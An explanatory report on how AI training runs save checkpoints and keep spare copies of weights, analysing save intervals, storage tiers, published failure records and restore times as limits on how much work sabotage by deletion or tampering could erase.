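# Checkpoints and spare copies of model weights as limits on digital attacks against AI training

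## What does an AI training run save, and what would an attacker try to erase?

A large AI model is stored as files of numbers. Companies produce those numbers in a training run, which uses thousands of specialised processors (graphics processing units, or GPUs) for weeks or months. Hardware on that scale fails so often that engineers treat crashes as routine. The training software saves its state to storage at short intervals so that engineers can restart from a saved state after a crash. They adopted this practice to deal with faulty chips and software bugs, but it also matters if an intruder breaks into the computers to delete the work.

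Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge it unlikely at present that states will sabotage rival AI projects, but they expect attacks once AI becomes central to weapons. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage. Whether this plan can work depends on how long sabotage would delay a rival's project.

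### The two stages of training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text. In post-training, developers train it further on smaller datasets so that it follows instructions, matches human preferences and gets better at particular skills such as coding.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, in unusual detail. That makes it a convenient example, although it is more than two years old and developers have since built larger models. Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 GPUs. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, puts the run at 54 days in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*.

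An hour of pre-training usually uses more computing than an hour of post-training. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *ByteCheckpoint* that post-training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, typically run on fewer GPUs because their datasets are smaller. An attacker would therefore destroy more work there by erasing a day of pre-training than a day of post-training. A developer who loses all of the post-training can also restart that stage from the pre-trained files.

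### Weights, optimizer state and checkpoints

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, stored as files. Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Training changes the weights in small steps. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence within each step. The software runs a batch of data through the model and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. It then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights.

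Most developers use Adam or a close relative, and Adam does not rely on the newest gradient alone. For every weight *w* it keeps two running averages, *m* of the gradient *g* and *v* of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1, η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula leaves out a correction that matters mainly early in a run. The average *m* smooths out noise between batches, while *v* shortens the steps for weights whose gradients have been large. Both depend on past gradients, which the weights do not record, so nobody can work out the averages from the weights. They make up the optimizer state, the extra numbers the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Without them, training cannot resume exactly where it stopped. The documentation for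 PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, lists the optimizer state among the things to save for resuming a run.

A developer left with only the weights after an attack can start a new phase of training from them, with both of the optimizer's averages reset to zero, as people do when they adapt a published model. Training would not follow the same path as before, and the engineers might need time to stabilize it, but the weights hold most of the progress from the earlier computing. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the optimizer state as essential to a successful restart, which is right for resuming the same run but too strong as a statement about what survives an attack.

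A checkpoint is a saved snapshot of the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data. Without the data position, the model might see some text twice and miss other text. Wan and colleagues also list smaller items: the step number, the learning-rate schedule (the η above) and the state of the random-number generator. With all of these saved, the restart can be exact. Wan and colleagues tested this on a production run of a 175-billion-parameter language model, which trained for several days on 2,080 GPUs and resumed from checkpoints along the way. When the machine layout stayed the same, the loss before and after each restart matched exactly.

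### How large the files are

Developers commonly round each weight to 16 bits, or 2 bytes, to run a model. At that precision, 405 billion weights take 810 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Training needs more space because the optimizer works on a master copy of the weights at 32 bits, or 4 bytes, and each of the two running averages takes another 4 bytes per weight. Epoch AI accordingly assumes three 4-byte values per weight, or 4,860 GB (about 4.9 TB) for this model.

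| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size at 405 billion parameters | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 1 | 405 GB | Running the model |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 810 GB | Running the model |
| 32-bit weights and two averages | 12 | 4.9 TB | Resuming training |
| The same, plus a 16-bit working copy | 14 | 5.7 TB | Resuming training |

Han and colleagues' 14-byte count includes the rounded copy of the weights that the GPUs compute with. Engineers can leave that copy out of the checkpoint because the software can recreate it from the master weights.

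Epoch AI assumed its 4.9 TB total for Meta's run, while Meta itself gives a range of 1 MB to 4 GB of saved state per GPU. Spread evenly over 16,384 GPUs, 4.9 TB would be about 0.3 GB each, which fits the range but doesn't confirm the total. A measured checkpoint supports the 12-byte rule better. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) itemises a checkpoint that the Allen Institute for AI saved at step 10,000 of a run with 166.7 billion parameters. It took up 1,863 GiB (about 2.0 TB), with 621 GiB each for the master weights and the two averages. The counters, data position, random-number state and configuration together took up roughly 40 MB.

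A thief needs only the weights, about a sixth of the full state, while the owner of an interrupted run needs all 4.9 TB. Even a reduced version of the weights can be enough for the thief. In an announcement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Meta described cutting the 405B weights from 16 bits to 8 so that the model could run within a single server. The weights and the optimizer state may also be stored differently. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), training systems typically write the weights as one consolidated file, so that people can use the model at any time, while each GPU writes only its own piece, or shard, of the optimizer state. Wan and colleagues, however, describe a system that splits the weights into shards as well. Either way, engineers need every shard of the same snapshot to resume the run exactly.

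### Stealing, altering and erasing

Security specialists sort attacks by which of three properties they damage, and Banerjee and Aarne apply this scheme to AI. Confidentiality means that weights, training data and users' inputs stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, data or machines. Availability means that the systems work when people need them. An attacker can try to steal a model, alter it, erase it or stop work on it. Deleting a checkpoint is an attack on availability because the owner can no longer use it.

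Spare copies don't protect against theft, and they probably make it easier, because a thief needs only one copy and each new one must also be guarded. Developers often move checkpoints during ordinary work. Wan and colleagues counted how often ByteDance's engineers had to rearrange a checkpoint to fit a different set of machines over six months, and found 1,870 cases of resuming pre-training, 13,080 of moving a model from one stage or task to another, and 19,844 of loading it for evaluation. The count covers text, image and video models and omits restarts on an unchanged layout, so it understates recovery. It still shows that engineers often load checkpoints for reasons unrelated to crashes. Some of these uses may leave extra copies behind, but an evaluation needs only the weights, so a copy left over from one would not be enough to resume the run exactly.

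Spare copies help against tampering only if somebody notices the change and an intact copy survives from before it. The software that writes checkpoints will save an altered model just as it saves a sound one, so a week of hourly snapshots taken after the tampering would all contain the change. Keeping old files therefore matters as much as making new ones. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance keeps all its checkpoint files so that engineers can trace problems back, and moves the older ones to slower, cheaper disks.

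Spare copies help most against erasure, because an attacker must find and destroy every copy of a model to erase it. In the extreme case, the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with the pre-trained and post-trained weights of Llama 3.1 405B. No intrusion into Meta's computers could now erase every copy. A model still in training lacks this protection because its only copies are the ones its developer has made.

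An attacker who disables the machines, or the software that manages them, can halt a run without touching any checkpoint. Like erasing checkpoints, this is an attack on availability. Banerjee and Aarne regard availability as already well protected, because companies lose revenue and customers during outages. That argument is convincing for paid services but weaker for training, where a week's delay interrupts no customer. A company that plans sensibly for ordinary outages may also not have planned for an attack by a hostile state.

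The word "sabotage" can refer to more than one category in this scheme. Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" for poisoning a model to make it perform worse, which is an attack on integrity. In debates about rivalry between states, "sabotage" also covers wiping data and shutting down machines.

### The claim, and two ways it could fail

The claim under examination has two parts. Saving often limits how much work an attack can erase, because the owner loses only the progress made since the latest surviving checkpoint. Keeping many copies makes complete destruction unlikely, because the attacker has to reach all of them.

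Suppose a run saves once an hour and an intruder wipes every training machine but misses the storage system. The owner loses at most an hour of progress, and half an hour on average if the attack is equally likely at any moment. For a run like Meta's, Epoch AI calculates that saving every four minutes would waste the least time, which would also reduce this loss. Where the copies are kept determines which failures they survive. Han and colleagues keep recent changes in the memory of both the machine that made them and a neighbouring machine, and full snapshots in remote storage. The local memory survives a software crash, the neighbour's memory survives the breakdown of one machine, and the remote storage survives the loss of a whole rack.

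Engineers built these arrangements for accidents, but an attacker may target the backups. Even if some survive, the claim could mislead in two ways.

A checkpoint is of no use until there are machines to load it on, so the time lost to an attack includes the restore time, which runs from the stop until trusted machines are training again. Epoch AI notes that setting up new machines from scratch can take hours even when the rest of the cluster is healthy and nobody doubts its software. After an intrusion, the owner may have to treat all of that software as suspect. Rebuilding could then take several weeks, even if the deletion erased only four minutes of computing.

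An attacker could also spoil the training undetected and leave the files alone. The run would continue and the software would save every checkpoint on schedule, but all the recent copies would be bad. Banerjee and Aarne think that a plain loss of capability is relatively easy to catch with performance monitoring and benchmark tests, and that hidden behaviours are much harder to find. Even a loss of capability may be caught late. The engineers then have to go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering began, and they lose all the training done since, however many copies they have. The size of that loss depends on the detection delay, the time between the start of the tampering and its discovery.

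## How does a training run save its state, and how often?

At each save, the training software has to copy several terabytes out of thousands of GPUs without delaying them for long. The overhead of saving determines the checkpoint interval, the time between checkpoints, and therefore how much work a crash or an intruder can erase.

### One save, step by step

A save begins between two training steps, after every GPU has finished updating its weights. If the software copied some shards before an update and others after it, the checkpoint would mix two versions of the model. Each GPU copies its shard into the main memory of its host machine, which then writes the shard to disk or sends it across the network.

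The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to make the GPUs wait until all the files have reached storage. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this slows a run that saves after every step. On four machines, a step of a small language model took 1.77 seconds, and pausing for each save made training 9.5 times slower. Writing the files in the background while the GPUs went on to the next step still made it 8.45 times slower. Splitting the files among the machines reduced the slowdown to 3.5 times.

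Background copying works because the weights don't change while the GPUs compute the next gradient, so the software can copy them before the next update. It still slows training, because copying data out of a GPU interferes with the computation on it, and because the software must finish writing one checkpoint before it starts the next, or main memory would fill up. A run that saves every hundred steps spreads this slowdown over all hundred.

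The software also has to confirm that every shard of a checkpoint has arrived. In Han and colleagues' system, each GPU's process uploads its shards and then writes a small marker to show that it has finished. One coordinating process checks that all the markers are there and publishes a final signal for the whole set. After a crash, the software ignores any checkpoint without that signal. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two buffers in memory, so if a machine fails while one is filling, the other still holds the copy from the previous step.

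A checkpoint can't be used until it has fully reached storage. If a background save takes five minutes and the machines fail just before it finishes, the owner has to go back to the previous save. The most training time a failure can erase is therefore the checkpoint interval plus the time a save takes to complete.

### One restore, step by step

Loading the files is only one part of a restart. In *FFTrainer*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed each stage on 128 GPUs, comparing their own system with Gemini, an earlier research system unrelated to Google's models of the same name.

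| Stage of the restart | Gemini | FFTrainer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | 15 s | 6 s |
| Starting the software environment | 392 s | 7 s |
| Installing the libraries | 421 s | 0 s |
| Reconnecting the GPUs and loading the state | 166 s | 16 s |
| Total | 994 s | 29 s |

Most of the improvement came from preparing machines in advance. Zhao and colleagues put a complete software package on every machine, so a replacement was ready within seconds. After an intrusion, the owner could not trust those packages, so recovery would again include at least the 813 seconds for starting the environment and installing libraries.

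Once the machines can communicate again, they must all restart from the same checkpoint. Han and colleagues' software finds the newest full checkpoint that each process can reach and picks the oldest of these. If fifteen processes can reach step 1,050 and the sixteenth can reach only step 1,000, all sixteen go back to step 1,000. Each then fetches the shards it needs from the nearest surviving copy.

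After a run reloads a checkpoint, it must redo the steps it had completed since that checkpoint was saved. Normally the GPUs repeat the whole computation on the same data. Han and colleagues shorten this by saving a compressed copy of every gradient between full checkpoints and feeding these copies back through the optimizer. For 100 steps of a 20-billion-parameter model, this took 16.6 seconds, compared with 239.3 seconds for recomputing them. The compression keeps only about 1% of the entries in large gradients, so the restored weights differ slightly from the ones that were lost. They found that this did not worsen the loss, but they tested it on a model with only 124 million parameters.

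### Deriving the best interval

Saving more often slows training down but reduces the work that must be repeated after each failure. A short formula gives the interval between saves that wastes the least time in total.

Let *c* be the training time that one save costs, *t* the checkpoint interval and *M* the mean time between failures, the average running time between unplanned stops. Saving takes up a share *c/t* of the run. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so it erases *t*/2 of work on average. Failures come once every *M*, so repeated work takes up a share *t*/(2*M*). The total share lost is

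L(t) = c/t + t/(2M)

The first term falls as *t* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum:

−c/t² + 1/(2M) = 0, so t = √(2cM)

At this interval the two terms are equal and the total loss is √(2*c*/*M*). Engineers call the result the Young/Daly rule. Epoch AI derived it independently and then traced it to a 1974 publication by Young.

For a run like Meta's, Epoch AI assumes one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. With 16,384 GPUs, the average time between failures, *M*, is 3.05 hours, or about 11,000 seconds. Writing a 4,860 GB checkpoint at 2 TB per second takes 2.43 seconds. The best interval between checkpoints is then √(2 × 2.43 × 11,000), or about 231 seconds, just under four minutes. At that interval, the run loses 1.05% of its time to writing checkpoints and another 1.05% to redoing work lost in failures, for a total of 2.1%.

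The cost of a save matters a great deal. The table keeps *M* at 3.05 hours and changes only *c*.

| Training time one save costs | Best interval | Share of time lost | Average work erased by a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 2.8 min | 1.5% | 1.4 min |
| 2.43 s | 3.9 min | 2.1% | 1.9 min |
| 30 s | 13.5 min | 7.4% | 6.8 min |
| 5 min | 43 min | 23% | 21 min |

The top row uses Bhardwaj and colleagues' estimate that a save would lengthen one of Meta's 4.58-second steps by 28%. They put the best interval at 32 steps, or 2.4 minutes, close to the 2.8 minutes in the table. The bottom row applies only if training stops for the full five minutes. A five-minute save in the background might delay training by a few seconds, and *c* includes only that delay.

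### How often developers really save

Epoch AI calculated the four-minute interval; Meta did not report it as its practice. The calculation assumes that the checkpoint gets the full 2 TB per second of storage bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues call a much longer interval, 30 minutes, typical, citing ByteDance and Meta. Bhardwaj and colleagues also attribute a 30-minute interval to Meta, but they trace it to earlier work on recommendation models, so it is weak evidence about Llama 3.

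Under Epoch AI's other assumptions, a run that saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes would lose 8.3% of its time, or about four and a half days out of 54. That is a large loss, but a team with slower storage might accept it. A reasonable guess is that a well-run project loses between a few minutes and half an hour of work when its machines stop but its storage survives.

The formula also leaves out the time a restart takes. Epoch AI estimates that reloading Meta's checkpoint would take about five minutes, because many GPUs need overlapping parts of the same files. Five minutes every 3.05 hours is another 2.8% of the run, more than saving and repeated work combined. The reload time doesn't change the best interval between checkpoints, because it is the same however old the checkpoint is.

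On the largest clusters the short formula breaks down. It assumes that a run rarely fails twice within one interval. Xie and colleagues take figures from Meta's work on clusters of about 100,000 GPUs, where a failure comes roughly every 18 minutes and the software commonly saves every 100 steps of about 20 seconds, or every 33 minutes. Most attempts to get from one save to the next would then fail. Epoch AI's fuller model gives the expected time per interval as

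M(e^(t/M) − 1) + c

With these figures, 33 minutes of progress would take about 97 minutes, not counting restarts, each of which stalls the job for about 10 minutes. No developer would train that way for long. Developers can instead save more often, keep the healthy machines running when one fails, or recover so quickly that failures hardly matter. Keeping copies in memory makes all of these easier.

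### Where the copies go

Engineers keep checkpoints in several places because the fastest places to write are also the easiest to lose.

| Where the copy sits | What it survives | What destroys it or puts it out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the same machine | A software crash | A reboot or breakdown of that machine |
| Memory of a neighbouring machine | The breakdown of one machine | A power cut or other fault that stops both |
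| Disk in the same machine | A reboot or power cut | The loss of the machine or its disk |
| Cluster storage | The loss of every training machine | The loss of the storage system or the building |
| Remote object storage | The loss of the site, if it sits elsewhere | Deletion by someone with the right access |

*Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025) describes how Google combines two kinds of memory copy with object storage. Each machine writes its checkpoint to its own memory, and the software then copies it to a "near" machine with a fast connection and a "far" one in a different part of the cluster. The near machine is quicker to reach, but machines close together are more likely to fail at the same time. The software also backs up selected checkpoints to Google's object storage, a service that keeps files on many disks and lets customers reach them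 over a network.

Messer and Kakurin, engineers at Google, say that customers could previously save only once every 30 minutes and might wait another 30 minutes to reload. With the new system, saves take under five minutes and restores under a minute on thousands of machines. In a job with 35,000 chips, the system raised effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on progress that the run keeps, by 6.59%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they were measured at a much larger scale than the academic tests.

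Han and colleagues choose a neighbour in the same rack to avoid slow traffic between racks. On 16 GPUs with 20-billion-parameter models, each save took 3.1 to 3.2 seconds, compared with 11.5 to 20 seconds for three earlier systems. Those saves contain compressed updates, and the system saves full checkpoints less often. Recovery took about 9 seconds after a software crash, 18 after the loss of one machine and 24 to 26 after a simulated power cut to the whole rack. The power-cut figure includes loading and repeated steps but not rebooting the machines.

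The systems built by Xie and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues can save after every step because they copy less data. In most large runs, several groups of GPUs each hold the same weights and work on different batches of data. If one machine breaks down, its replacement can get the weights from another group, so the software needs to copy only the optimizer state, which the groups divide among themselves. Xie and colleagues' system also replaces the failed machine without restarting the whole job. Recovery took 17 seconds on 32 GPUs and 30 seconds on 512, compared with 150 seconds for an ordinary restart from a checkpoint.

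Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the copy off the GPU machines. During training, the GPUs already exchange gradients over the network. A programmable switch sends copies of these gradients to a few ordinary servers, which apply the same optimizer update to their own copy of the model. On a test cluster of 12 GPU machines and 4 such servers, the system saved the model after every step with almost no slowdown. It cut the repeated work after each failure by 80% to 97.1% compared with existing systems.

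### What happens when the whole cluster stops

Memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and usually when an operator reinstalls the machine. If an intruder shuts down or wipes the whole cluster, every copy in memory is lost, and the owner must restart from the latest complete checkpoint in storage.

The latest stored checkpoint could be hours old. Zhao and colleagues write a complete set of files only about every 500 steps, as a backup. Their test models took between 11 and 77 seconds per step, so 500 steps would take between an hour and a half and almost eleven hours. Xie and colleagues model a job that writes to storage every 5,000 steps of 2.08 seconds, or every 2.9 hours. One of their simulated failures came 2,366 steps after the latest stored checkpoint. Recovery took about half a minute using copies kept in memory, without which the run would have had to repeat 82 minutes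 of work.

A team that adopts these systems could therefore lose less time to accidents but become more exposed to sabotage. Once copies in memory handle nearly every hardware failure, engineers have less reason to write to storage often. Epoch AI concludes that fast storage is no longer critical for recovering from hardware failures, but that fires, earthquakes and power cuts still require remote copies. An owner who fears an attack should treat intruders as another reason for remote copies, and set the storage interval by how much work the project can tolerate repeating. Saving to storage every half hour would take little time, since each save pauses the GPUs for only a few seconds.

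Fast recovery also depends on spare machines. For a cluster of a million GPUs, Epoch AI expects about 20 machines to fail every hour and suggests keeping 480 spares, enough for a day. The cluster would have 125,000 machines in all, so the spares would be little help if an attack disabled most of the machines.

### The chance of losing every copy in memory

Random hardware failures almost never destroy all the copies in memory. Epoch AI gives a formula for the expected number of such losses in a run. Writing *k* for the number of copies, *T* for the length of the run, *s* for the length of a step, *N* for the number of GPUs and λ for the failure rate of a machine, it is

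F = (T/s) × (N/k) × (λs)^k

The first factor is the number of steps, the second is the number of groups of GPUs that protect one another, and the last is the chance that all *k* members of a group fail during the same step. The software renews the copies at every step, so failures in different steps do no harm.

Epoch AI's example is a 60-day run on 1,000 GPUs, with 10-second steps and each machine failing once per 8,000 hours on average. The run has 518,400 steps, and keeping two copies divides the machines into 500 groups. The chance that a given machine fails in a given step is 10 seconds divided by 8,000 hours, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. Squaring this gives the chance that both machines in a group fail in the same step. Multiplying by the number of steps and groups gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ expected losses per run, or one in 32,000 runs. Epoch AI gives one in 533, which is 60 times too frequent for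 its inputs, apparently because it confused seconds with minutes. The same error affects its result for three copies, which should be one loss in about 138 billion runs instead of 2.3 billion.

All these numbers assume that machines fail independently, but machines in a real data centre share switches and power supplies. Xie and colleagues calculate the risk both ways for a run of 100,000 steps in which each piece of the optimizer state has one extra copy. If failures are independent, the chance of losing both copies of any piece is about 1 in 78,000. If whole groups of machines fail together, each group having a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per step, the chance rises to 12.8% even when the two copies sit in different groups. A second extra copy in a third group brings it back to about 1 in 78,000. If both copies sat in the same group, a single shared failure would destroy them, and each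 group would fail about ten times during the run.

Where copies are stored matters even when failures are random. Zhao and colleagues arrange the machines in a ring and store each machine's copy on the next, so two failures can destroy both a machine's state and its copy only if the machines are neighbours. If two machines out of *N* fail at random, the chance that they are neighbours is 2/(*N* − 1), or 13% for 16 machines and 0.1% for 2,000. Because the formula assumes random failures, it can't estimate how likely it is that an attacker who controls the cluster's management software will stop every machine in the same minute.

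### How long developers keep old checkpoints

Recovery from a crash needs only the newest complete checkpoint, so systems built for crashes tend to delete the rest. Google's software removes older checkpoints once every machine has saved the latest one, but first waits for any ongoing backup to object storage to finish. Messer and Kakurin say that these backups happen regularly, but don't say how often or how long they are kept. Han and colleagues' system deletes more aggressively, leaving a single full checkpoint of 228 GiB in remote storage after each cleanup. In the same test, a conventional system had accumulated 1,140 GiB by step 100.

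ByteDance, by contrast, keeps every checkpoint, which is expensive when saves are frequent. A run that saved 4.9 TB every four minutes would produce about 1.7 petabytes a day. Keeping one full checkpoint per day would take only about 260 TB over 54 days, and storing that would cost little compared with the run itself. Copying each daily checkpoint off site would also be easy, since 4.9 TB takes a little over an hour to send on a 10-gigabit connection.

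Deleting old files is riskier when each save contains only part of the model. In *LayerCheck*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed software for post-training that saves a layer only when its weights have changed enough since its last save. This cut the volume of checkpoint data by up to 22.6 times, and after a restart the loss stayed within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run's. A restore has to combine layers saved up to about 1,000 steps apart, so an owner who archives only the newest files from such a run would not have a complete model.

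Deleting old checkpoints is also risky when tampering goes unnoticed. If a team using Han and colleagues' cleanup rule learned that an intruder had altered the weights a day earlier, the only full checkpoint left in that system would already contain the change.

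## What do published failure records from large runs show?

The intervals and restart times above come mostly from formulas, simulations and tests on small clusters. Several companies have also published how often their real training runs stopped and how much time they lost.

Meta has published the most failure records from large runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers 54 days of pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months on RSC-1 and RSC-2, two Meta clusters where researchers run jobs of many sizes.

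*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job and ByteRobust, the software that diagnoses and restarts ByteDance's failed jobs. The smallest record, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), covers the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of 504 GPUs in South Korea.

| Run or cluster | Period | Unplanned stops | Stops per 1,000 servers per day | Time lost | Handled automatically |
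|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, up to 16,384 GPUs | 54 days | 419 | 3.8 | Under 10% | All but 3 |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | About 73 days | 678 | 2.3 | 3–5% | Often; no exact share |
| ByteDance job, 9,600 GPUs | 3 months | No count | No rate | 3% | At least 66%, across 19 jobs this size or larger |
| Solar Open, 504 GPUs | 55 days | 23 | 7.1 | 22.6 hours of repeated work, plus downtime | 4 of 21 recoveries |
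| RSC-1, 16,000 GPUs | 11 months | No count | 6.5 | Under 10% for the largest jobs (estimate) | Any job that a health check stops |
| RSC-2, 8,000 GPUs | 11 months | No count | 2.3 | Under 10% for the largest jobs (estimate) | Any job that a health check stops |

Some entries were calculated from the published figures. Llama's rate is based on 419 stops in 54 days on 2,048 servers of eight GPUs each, and Solar Open's is based on one stop every 56.2 hours on 60 servers. Meta doesn't give the duration of its 32,000-GPU job, but 678 stops at a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day would take about 73 days. The estimates for RSC-1 and RSC-2 assume that jobs save a checkpoint every hour and restart in five minutes.

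The failure rate per server differs threefold between these clusters and changes over time. On RSC-1, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. A driver bug caused one peak, and bad network links on a handful of servers caused another. A forecast based on one cluster can therefore be far off for another. From the RSC-1 data, Kokolis and colleagues projected a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs, but Llama's pre-training, on newer machines, stopped unexpectedly about once every 3.1 hours.

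### How much time each stop cost Meta

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that effective training time was more than 90% of elapsed time. Over 54 days, that leaves less than 130 hours for repeated work, restarts, maintenance and any pauses for saving, or an average of less than 19 minutes for each of the 419 unplanned stops. Meta's engineers also stopped the job 47 times for firmware upgrades and changes to settings or data. Those stops used some of the 130 hours, so the average for unplanned stops was probably lower still.

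The calculation assumes that the 90% applies to these particular 54 days, which Meta doesn't state. It also gives only an average, so Llama's record limits the length of a typical stop much better than that of the longest ones. If the three stops that needed significant manual work had taken ten hours each, the total would still fit the 90% figure as long as the other 416 averaged no more than about 14 minutes.

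Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate the training time lost to the same stops if Meta had saved every 30 minutes. Each stop would erase 15 minutes of progress on average, or 4,096 GPU-hours, and all 419 would erase about 105 hours. The 90% figure would then leave about 25 hours for restarts, or less than four minutes each. Epoch AI estimates that reloading the checkpoint alone takes five minutes, which would bring the total to about 140 hours, more than the 90% figure allows. Meta therefore probably saved somewhat more often than every 30 minutes, although an interval as long as 25 minutes would fit.

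Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3–5% of its time to recovery. At 2.3 stops per 1,000 servers per day, a job of that size stops about nine times a day, or once every 2.6 hours, so recovery took between five and eight minutes per stop. That is less than half the 19-minute upper limit for Llama's earlier job, which used half as many GPUs.

Kokolis and colleagues count the restart time plus half the checkpoint interval as lost each time a run stops. A 16,000-GPU run on RSC-1 would stop about 13 times a day. With five-minute restarts, it would reach about 70% effective training time if it saved a checkpoint every hour and 93% if it saved one every five minutes.

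### Restarting Solar Open took longer than repeating the work

Lablup's record of the Solar Open cluster separates repeated work from restart time, unlike Llama's. The cluster trained for 1,294 hours and stopped abnormally 23 times, a mean time between failures of 56.2 hours. The engineers used storage traffic to find the last checkpoint before each stop, then measured how much training was lost after it. The loss averaged 0.98 hours per stop and totaled 22.6 hours, or 1.7% of the training time.

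For most of the run, the software saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours. Each save took about 18 seconds, and by the Young/Daly rule the best interval was 45 minutes. The average loss includes both deliberate stops and unexpected failures. When operators ended a session just after a save, they lost a few minutes of training, while some unexpected failures erased two to three hours.

Getting the job running again took longer in total than repeating the lost work. Loading the checkpoint and the training data alone took 33 minutes on average. Median downtime was 1.9 hours in the four cases where software restarted the job and 3.3 hours in the 17 cases where people did. The longest recovery took 53 hours, more than the 22.6 hours of repeated work. Lablup attributes the long recoveries to failures at night or on weekends.

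The gap between 1.9 and 3.3 hours is weak evidence for automation, because four cases are very few and software tends to succeed on the easy ones. Eight of the software's 12 series of restarts never got the job training again, and most of these involved software or network errors that a restart could not fix. In one series, the job failed 30 times in a row.

The contrast with Llama, where people had to do significant work on only three stops, probably reflects staffing and tools more than size. A smaller project with slower storage and three spare servers can lose more time per stop than a much larger one, even though it stops far less often. The time needed to restore a run after sabotage may therefore depend more on the victim's preparation than on the number of GPUs.

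### What stopped the runs, and what software could fix

Hardware caused about 78% of the unplanned stops in both of Meta's large jobs. In Llama's pre-training, faulty GPUs and their memory caused 59% of the unplanned stops according to Meta's text, or 64% by the counts in its table. Software bugs caused another 13%. Wan, Liu and colleagues write that hardware failures came every 2.78 hours during that run, but this figure matches all 466 stops, including the planned ones. Hardware failures alone came about every four hours.

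On ByteDance's platform, Wan, Liu and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs. Engineers deliberately caused 17% of them by restarting jobs to change code or data. Errors in CUDA, the Nvidia software that runs programs on GPUs, made up 36%. Most of the jobs were presumably much smaller than a frontier run, so these percentages may not apply to one.

ByteRobust checks every machine at intervals of seconds and tries simple repairs before complicated ones. Four methods resolved about two-thirds of the failures in 19 jobs on 9,600 or more GPUs. Removing a machine that had failed a check resolved 32.5%, restarting the job unchanged 22.7%, and going back to an earlier version of the code 9.2%. For 1.2%, ByteRobust had to rerun a small version of the job on different groups of machines to find the faulty one.

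The time to find a fault varies far more than the time to restart. When a machine reports an error, detection takes about a minute and finding the machine takes 2 to 15 minutes. A job that hangs without an error message may sit idle for 30 or 60 minutes before the communication software times out. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose a hang by hand.

Hardware that silently returns wrong results takes the longest to find. Meta traced 37 stops on its 32,000-GPU job to numerical faults on seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of tests to find one such fault. Meta attributed six stops during Llama training to silent corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training.

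These records also leave out machines that keep working but slow down. GPUs in a large job wait for one another at every step, so one slow server can delay them all. Lablup cites research on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs in which slow machines affected 59% of the jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed those jobs by 35% on average. Effective training time does not reflect this loss, because a slow step still counts as useful training.

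### Clusters of 100,000 GPUs

With a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to 10 minutes, a run on 100,000 GPUs would train for eight of every 18 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the effective training time at 44%, before subtracting the time needed to repeat lost work.

Restarts slow down as clusters grow because all the GPUs must reconnect. Meta found that reconnecting took about 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal one. If the job gives up all its machines and requests a new set, the request can take five minutes, although reserving a few spare machines shortens it. Meta could not repeat these measurements enough to average out the noise, because experiments on that scale cost too much.

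The 18-minute figure may be pessimistic. Salpekar and colleagues present it as an estimate in one place and as production data in another, and it nearly matches the interval RSC-1's failure rate would give for 12,500 servers. For the same number of servers, the failure rate from Llama's pre-training would give one stop every 30 minutes, and the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would give one every 50 minutes. If each restart took 10 minutes, a stop every 50 minutes would leave 80% of the time for training, including time spent repeating lost work.

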